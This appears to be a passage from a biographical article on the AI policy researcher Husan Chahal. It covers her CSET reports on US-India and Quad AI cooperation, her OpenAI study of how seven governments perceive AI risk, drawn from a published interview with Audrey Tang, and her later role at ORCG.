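Cooperation looks easy because so much logistics takes place in safe, predictable settings, but it matters most when an enemy is attacking the supply lines. The authors recognised that AI would be much harder to use in those conditions. They argued that better maintenance in peacetime still makes forces readier for war, which is true but a more modest benefit.

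They recommended common standards for sharing non-sensitive data, joint research, partnerships with companies, and the use of AI logistics tools in military exercises. To ease the concerns about data, they suggested techniques such as federated learning, in which each country trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model, so the records never leave the country.

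Chahal applied the idea to India in *A Roadmap for India-US Military AI Collaboration*, which South Asian Voices republished from the website 9DashLine. India faced long supply lines and a possible war on two fronts, against China and Pakistan. It had bought American equipment, including MH-60R Seahawk helicopters. The Pentagon was already using machine learning to improve health reporting for its own H-60 fleet. Chahal thought shared equipment would let the two countries build AI tools without first reconciling different systems. She suggested trying the tools in the annual Yudh Abhyas and Malabar exercises, and proposed that India join the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group that then had 13 members.

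She acknowledged that cooperation would be difficult because India wanted to keep data within its borders and make more of its own weapons, while the United States was reluctant to share some defence technology. Her argument from shared equipment also has a limit she did not discuss. Much of India's arsenal is Russian in origin, and a model trained on American helicopters would be of little use for Russian tanks.

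Both governments have since made technology a larger part of the relationship. They launched an initiative on critical and emerging technology in January 2023, and Trump and Modi announced its successor, TRUST, in February 2025. A year later, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in an international series that began in Britain in 2023. ORF America's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* proposes that the two countries work together on AI in defence and several civilian fields, and invest jointly in Indian computing and data infrastructure. Chahal and her co-authors made a similar suggestion in 2021, describing India's lack of compute as an opportunity for the United States.

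### The Quad

In May 2022 Chahal, Ngor Luong, Sara Abdulla and Konaev published *Quad AI*, a CSET report on cooperation among the United States, India, Japan and Australia. They counted research papers from 2010 to 2020 and investments from 2010 to 2021. The four countries produced nearly 650,000 AI papers, more than the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations combined.

Americans had co-written at least 19% of the internationally co-authored AI papers of each of India, Japan and Australia, while no pairing among those three exceeded 4% of either country's international papers. The United States was also the largest foreign investor in all three countries' AI companies, while they invested little in one another. Japanese investors did put money into Indian AI companies, but Indian investors showed less interest in Japan.

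China was the top research partner of the United States and the second-largest partner of each of the other Quad members, India, Japan and Australia. US researchers worked with China more than with the rest of the Quad combined, and India, Japan and Australia each had closer research and investment ties with China than with one another. This is partly because China produces so much research that many countries will have it as a leading partner. Luong and Chahal acknowledged this in *The Future of the Quad's Technology Cooperation Hangs in the Balance* (2022), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, but they still worried about technology theft and about depending too much on China.

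According to CSET's *Summary of Quad AI*, 22% of India's internationally co-authored papers had an American co-author, just over half the 40% that follows from the 2021 numbers in the earlier work on India. The summary does not explain the difference, and one extra year of papers could hardly account for it. The summary may count a paper with co-authors from several foreign countries once for each country, which would reduce the American share. The United States is India's largest partner by either figure, but the difference between them does not show that the American share fell.

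The paper recommended that the three Indo-Pacific countries build direct ties by working together on shared problems, such as disaster management, and by lowering barriers to investment. It also recommended joint work on privacy-preserving AI, because differences over data rules were one of the group's main obstacles. It called for all four countries to coordinate export controls and foreign investment screening.

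### Allies, ethics, leading researchers and South Korea

Chahal's interest in alliances goes back to *Agile Alliances*, a 2020 CSET report she co-wrote, which argued that the United States must work with allies to promote liberal democratic values in AI and resist its use for authoritarian ends. The India brief and the Quad report both start from this view, but neither tests whether democracies that cooperate more on AI use it more responsibly.

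She also wrote about AI ethics for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. She focused on the many separate efforts by very different kinds of organisations to guide how people develop and use AI.

Two further data briefs appeared in 2023, according to CSET. One identified the most influential AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 and examined their backgrounds and careers. It ranked them by number of papers, citations and h-index, which combines the two. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. These rankings are a more direct way to study talent than the graduate counts in the India brief, but they cover only a small elite and favour people who publish over those who build commercial systems.

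The other brief assessed South Korea, which excelled at making semiconductors and was a world leader in AI patents. India, by contrast, could not make AI chips and had far more research papers than patents.

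## Research on AI risk at OpenAI and ORCG, from 2023

Chahal moved from CSET to OpenAI in February 2023, according to The Org. She worked on its geopolitics team. Sarah Shoker led the team's research on how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, might affect international security, according to her Lawfare page. Shoker had also co-written research on confidence-building measures for AI, steps rival states take to reduce mistrust and avoid accidental conflict.

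The geopolitics team was part of a larger policy research team. Chahal said the larger team studied OpenAI's current and potential effects on the world and recommended policies for advanced AI. Some of its work was for the company, and some was for governments and others outside. Miles Brundage was OpenAI's Head of Policy Research by August 2023, according to OpenAI's *AI Literacy* (2023).

The main source on Chahal's own work at OpenAI is *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs of her online conversation with Audrey Tang, then the digital minister. The transcript is undated, but the conversation almost certainly took place in the last days of October 2023. Tang mentioned OpenAI's new Preparedness Challenge, a contest for ideas about how people might misuse AI catastrophically, which Demirkol (2023) reported on 27 October in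 *OpenAI reveals Preparedness Challenge to mitigate AI risks*. Both speakers also spoke of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, which opened on 1 November, as upcoming.

### A study of seven governments

Chahal was studying AI risk perception, or how governments judge the nature, degree and urgency of AI's risks. The study covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands. Her team chose these countries because each has, or could have, an important role in the semiconductor supply chain. For example, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

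Chahal said this was simply a way to limit the study's scope. Tang thought it was more significant, because these were the "choke points" that could stop AI development. Taiwan had recently been through a severe drought. Tang said AI progress might have slowed by two years or more if Taiwan had been unable to supply water to the chipmaker TSMC.

The list leaves out China, a chipmaking country that Chahal had compared with the United States for years at CSET. It also leaves out the European Union as a body, although it was then negotiating its AI Act. Chahal did not explain either omission. The study could therefore show how far the United States and some of its partners agreed about AI risk, but not whether any of them agreed with China.

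The team first planned to rely mainly on published strategies, regulations and ethical guidelines. For Taiwan, it read a 2019 action plan and a report on the country's readiness for AI. Chahal's impression was that these documents acknowledged risks such as biased algorithms and a lack of transparency, but in little detail, and mostly relied on existing laws on personal data and cybersecurity.

The basic problem with this approach was that some governments had written far more about risk than others, so comparing them would have required several assumptions. A government that does not mention a risk may have dismissed it or never considered it, or its officials may be discussing it elsewhere.

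The team therefore added a second stage, in which it put the same written questions to officials in every country and placed their answers on a spectrum. Chahal then followed up in conversation. Her interview with Tang gives a partial picture of the questionnaire, which covered at least these subjects:

- whether AI development should speed up, continue at the same pace, slow down, pause or stop
- how often AGI came up in the official's work
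- whether managing AI risks would eventually require a new international governing body
- whether AI is a tool, and whether the biggest risk from generative AI is how people choose to use it

Most respondents worked in government, but the team also spoke to academics and people in civil society who had a credible influence on policy. Chahal had noticed that the role of such outsiders varied by country. US agencies consulted them at some stages of policymaking, while the Indian government worked with "knowledge partners" on its reports. Interviewing only officials would therefore have captured more of the thinking behind policy in some countries than in others.

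### Existential risk in policy documents

Chahal told Tang that the UK was the only country in the study whose policy documents discussed long-term existential risks from AI. These are risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. She asked whether officials in other countries discussed them in other settings.

Tang said they did in Taiwan. The digital ministry talked openly about the probability of "doom", extinction and limits on chips, and published the transcripts. Tang had also signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chahal apologised for not knowing about the ministry's discussions.

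Tang's answer supports Chahal's decision to go beyond policy documents, which alone would have made Taiwan look less worried than its digital minister was. It does not refute her finding, because a published conversation is not a policy document. Tang also said Taiwan's documents contained so little detail because Taiwan relied on the public to report risks to society, which governments can hardly measure by themselves. Taiwan had done the same with air pollution sensors and with a telephone line during the pandemic.

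The UK soon became less of an exception. Within days of the interview, every country in the study except Taiwan signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. But signing a joint declaration is a much smaller commitment than writing a national policy, and governments still disagree about what to do. In March 2026, a Taiwanese official told legislators that the EU was wary of AI and had banned some applications, while the US was reluctant to restrict it (Taipei Times, 2026). He was discussing regulation in general rather than catastrophic risk.

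### What the questionnaire could miss

Several of Tang's answers did not fit the questions well. Tang's view on the pace of AI development, for example, could not be placed on a scale from "speed up" to "stop". Tang said that about thirty researchers worked on making AI more capable for every one who worked on safety, and thought that calls for a pause came from anger about this gap and would lose their force if it closed. Chahal took this to mean that development should continue at the same speed while safety work caught up. Tang corrected her, saying that investment in safety should at least match investment in capability, and that development might then even accelerate, as a "race to safety".

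The question about a new international body had a similar problem. Tang had agreed that the world would eventually need one, but said it might be an extension of the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN forum. Tang cared more that people harmed by AI should have a seat, whatever their governments thought. An official who wanted a treaty organisation run by states could have given the same written answer as Tang.

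Tang strongly disagreed with the first of the two claims in the statement about tools and strongly agreed with the second. Tang's counterexample to the first was the algorithm that ranks posts on social media, which began as a way to get more clicks for advertisers but then learned to keep people scrolling and arguing, with nobody really in control of it. A respondent who could only agree or disagree with the whole statement could not have expressed this view.

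Differences over the meaning of AGI were harder to resolve. Chahal noted that some people use the term for AI that assists humans with many tasks, and others for a general intelligence comparable to a person's. Tang considered AGI a spectrum and thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had already crossed any useful threshold. If one official thinks AGI has arrived and another thinks it is decades away, their answers about its risks are hardly comparable.

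The follow-up interviews could correct some of these problems, but it wasn't always clear whom an official spoke for. Tang said they worked with the Taiwanese government rather than for it, and joked about being a "weird" policymaker because of long-standing ties to AI researchers. When Chahal asked for other officials to approach, Tang directed her to an AI centre linked to Taiwan's science council and named a panel of mostly professors. A sample built from such referrals could easily overstate how much the rest of the government thought about extinction.

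The timing of the interviews also mattered. Tang was especially concerned about synthetic media and election meddling because Taiwan was to hold a national election in January 2024. These issues were less urgent at the time in democracies that voted in other months. In a single round of interviews, some of these temporary worries would look like national differences.

### Chahal's own views

Chahal asked most of the questions and put several positions to Tang without endorsing them. When she asked about a pause in AI development, for example, she described the arguments for and against it but did not say which she found convincing. She gave her own opinions mainly near the end, after Tang asked why the subject interested her.

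She said people in Washington and Silicon Valley saw AI risks very differently, and that governments differed too. Any future effort to govern AI would need countries to cooperate, which would be harder if everyone was "speaking a different language" about risk. She hoped that knowing what officials thought would make some of those conversations easier.

This argument is reasonable but applies only to disagreements that come from misunderstanding. Two governments may understand each other and still want different things, for instance because only one has a large AI industry. Chahal's earlier research on the Quad had found obstacles that did not come from misunderstanding, such as conflicting data rules. A common vocabulary would help negotiators identify such conflicts but not settle them.

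Her other main opinion was a reply to a question about OpenAI. In July 2023 the company had announced Superalignment, a project to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. Tang thought its manifesto had a "savior kind of feeling" and wondered whether OpenAI was now moving towards something more open. The company had just created its Preparedness team. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists four kinds of catastrophic risk that the team would track: personalised persuasion; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI that copies and adapts itself without human help.

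Chahal did not confirm Tang's interpretation, saying that OpenAI's thinking was still in progress and that the risks were very wide. Her study used seven categories of risk, and the team had been unsure how to frame them. She considered misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals, "a big component" of the problem because it could lead to catastrophe. But she was personally more comfortable with AI safety as a broad term that covers misalignment and other risks.

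A broad term like "safety" makes it easier to bring governments together, since an official worried about faked election videos and one worried about losing control of AI can both say they work on it. It can also hide how little they agree. Both might sign a promise to make AI safe and then fund completely different research. Chahal's study asked officials which risks they considered severe, which was a way to find out what they meant by safety.

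She also agreed with Tang that nothing in technology policy mattered more at the time, though she acknowledged that she might be "in my little bubble". She did not say how likely she thought a catastrophe was or when one might happen.

### Power and publication

Tang's most serious criticism was about whom this kind of research helps. Work that builds confidence between governments can lead to an agreement like the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But Tang, speaking as a member of civil society rather than as a minister, worried that it also "reinforces existing structural imbalances". Powerful actors who reach an understanding with one another tend to keep their power. Tang asked whether Chahal was trying to reconcile the sides or to use their conflict to change who holds power.

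Chahal replied that her team was only trying to gauge the different conversations and was "translating and contextualizing" them. This satisfied Tang, who took it to mean the study would not rush to smooth over disagreements.

Her answer did not address part of the criticism. OpenAI was translating the views of people who were mostly officials, and their governments might regulate the company. Knowing which risks each government took seriously could help OpenAI cooperate with regulators or lobby them. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the study for lobbying.

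The plans for sharing the results made this concern more serious. Chahal expected initial findings by December 2023, too late for the Bletchley summit. She warned that the study might never be published, because it required coordination with officials in several countries and involved confidentiality clauses. Contributors would receive it, as would OpenAI staff and some other researchers, case by case. Confidentiality may have made officials more candid, but it also meant that others might never be able to check or use the findings.

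The study does not appear to have been published, and no results from it are publicly known. Tang's own interview is public only because the ministry published the transcript. Tang had hoped the study would identify a danger that all the governments expected within a few years, so that they could pool money to prepare for it. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave greater freedom to publish as one of his reasons for leaving, but he did not discuss this study there.

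### ORCG

Chahal later joined ORCG, which began work in February 2023 and calls itself a "science-diplomacy organization" in its *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*. It connects experts with decision-makers and drafts policy proposals for governments. Its subjects include advanced AI, biological risks and threats to the food supply, such as a nuclear winter. In a review of its early work, ORCG counted four reports and four academic articles.

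ORCG's AI work has concentrated on European regulation. In 2024 it worked on implementing the EU AI Act and helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet some of the act's requirements. It also surveyed biosafety and biosecurity needs in Latin America that year, according to its *2024* review. Funding was a recurring concern, and the posts listed on EA Forum's *Guillem Bas* page include a public appeal for support in November 2024.

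ORCG's profile of Chahal lists her as an AI risk analyst. According to the profile, her work has featured in the European Parliament, the US House of Representatives and NATO, but it does not identify the work or how these institutions used it. No known ORCG publication names her as an author, so it is unclear what she contributed there.

Neither OpenAI nor ORCG has publicly stated when Chahal left OpenAI or joined ORCG. Her ORCG profile is undated, so it does not establish whether she still works there.
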